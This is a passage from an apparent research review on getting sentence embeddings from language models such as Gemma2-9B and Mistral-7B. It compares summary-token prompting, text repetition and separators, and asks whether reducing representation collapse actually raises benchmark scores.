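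The best average for Gemma2-9B comes from a method that prompts the model for the meaning of the text in one word and reads only the final vector. To predict the next token after that prompt, the model has to summarize the text. This supports the view that an ordinary final vector makes a poor embedding mainly because the model has prepared it for a different task. In Mistral-7B, however, the same method stayed far behind the mean.

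Hierarchical summary tokens did not help more as texts got longer in Ding and colleagues' results, although the researchers emphasise the benefit for long texts. On four datasets of long documents, the summary tokens improved on the plain mean by 2.6 points for Mistral-7B and 1.5 for Gemma2-9B when the models read 512 tokens, and by 2.1 and 1.2 when they read 8,192. In one case, a single summary token lowered Gemma2-9B's average at 8,192 tokens from 34.5 to 18.5, which fits the concern that one token has to hold too much.

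Hierarchical summary tokens took 8 to 20% more time and 10 to 18% more memory on the seven search datasets, while repeating the text took about three times as long and four times the memory. Hierarchical tokens scored only 53.6 at judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, against 68.5 for a single summary token and the one-word prompt. The best number of sentences per summary depended on document length, with one working better for short documents and several for long ones.

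The method also improved NV-Embed-v2, an embedding model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, by 1.6 to 2.2 points on three datasets. NV-Embed-v2 has no causal mask, so its early tokens can already attend to later ones, and the gain can't come from adding that ability. This also makes it less certain why the method improved the other models.

### Whether less collapse raises the scores

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect of commas on the vectors only in Gemma 7B, and Ding and colleagues tested summary tokens on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Dai and Fan also compared separators in Claude Sonnet 5, but they measured how far it could count, not its vectors. Attention sinks have been measured in models with up to 405 billion parameters, but the test that removed the start token from a large model used Gemma 7B. Lee and Clark's largest rewired model has 750 million parameters. None of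 these studies shows that reducing collapse improved a task score.

Lee and Clark come closest to measuring both. They measured how much the vectors at different positions differed at each layer. The rewired model's vectors were more distinct than the standard model's in the early and middle layers, but less distinct at the last layer. This measure compares positions within one prompt, so it can't show whether the final vectors of two different prompts stayed further apart.

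When a model receives a text twice, the second copy can attend to the first, so even its early words have access to the whole text. When Ding and colleagues blocked that attention, the average score on four sentence-similarity tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The score therefore depends on this attention, but this may be because it supplies missing context, whether or not any vectors had collapsed.

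A more direct test would vary the separators in Gemma 7B's counting task. A researcher could present the ones without separators, with commas, and in numbered groups, then measure the distances between final vectors and the accuracy of the answers. If commas improve accuracy by keeping the vectors apart, adding noise about as large as the extra distance should remove the improvement. If the improvement remains, commas must help in some other way, perhaps by making positions in the string easier for attention to locate.
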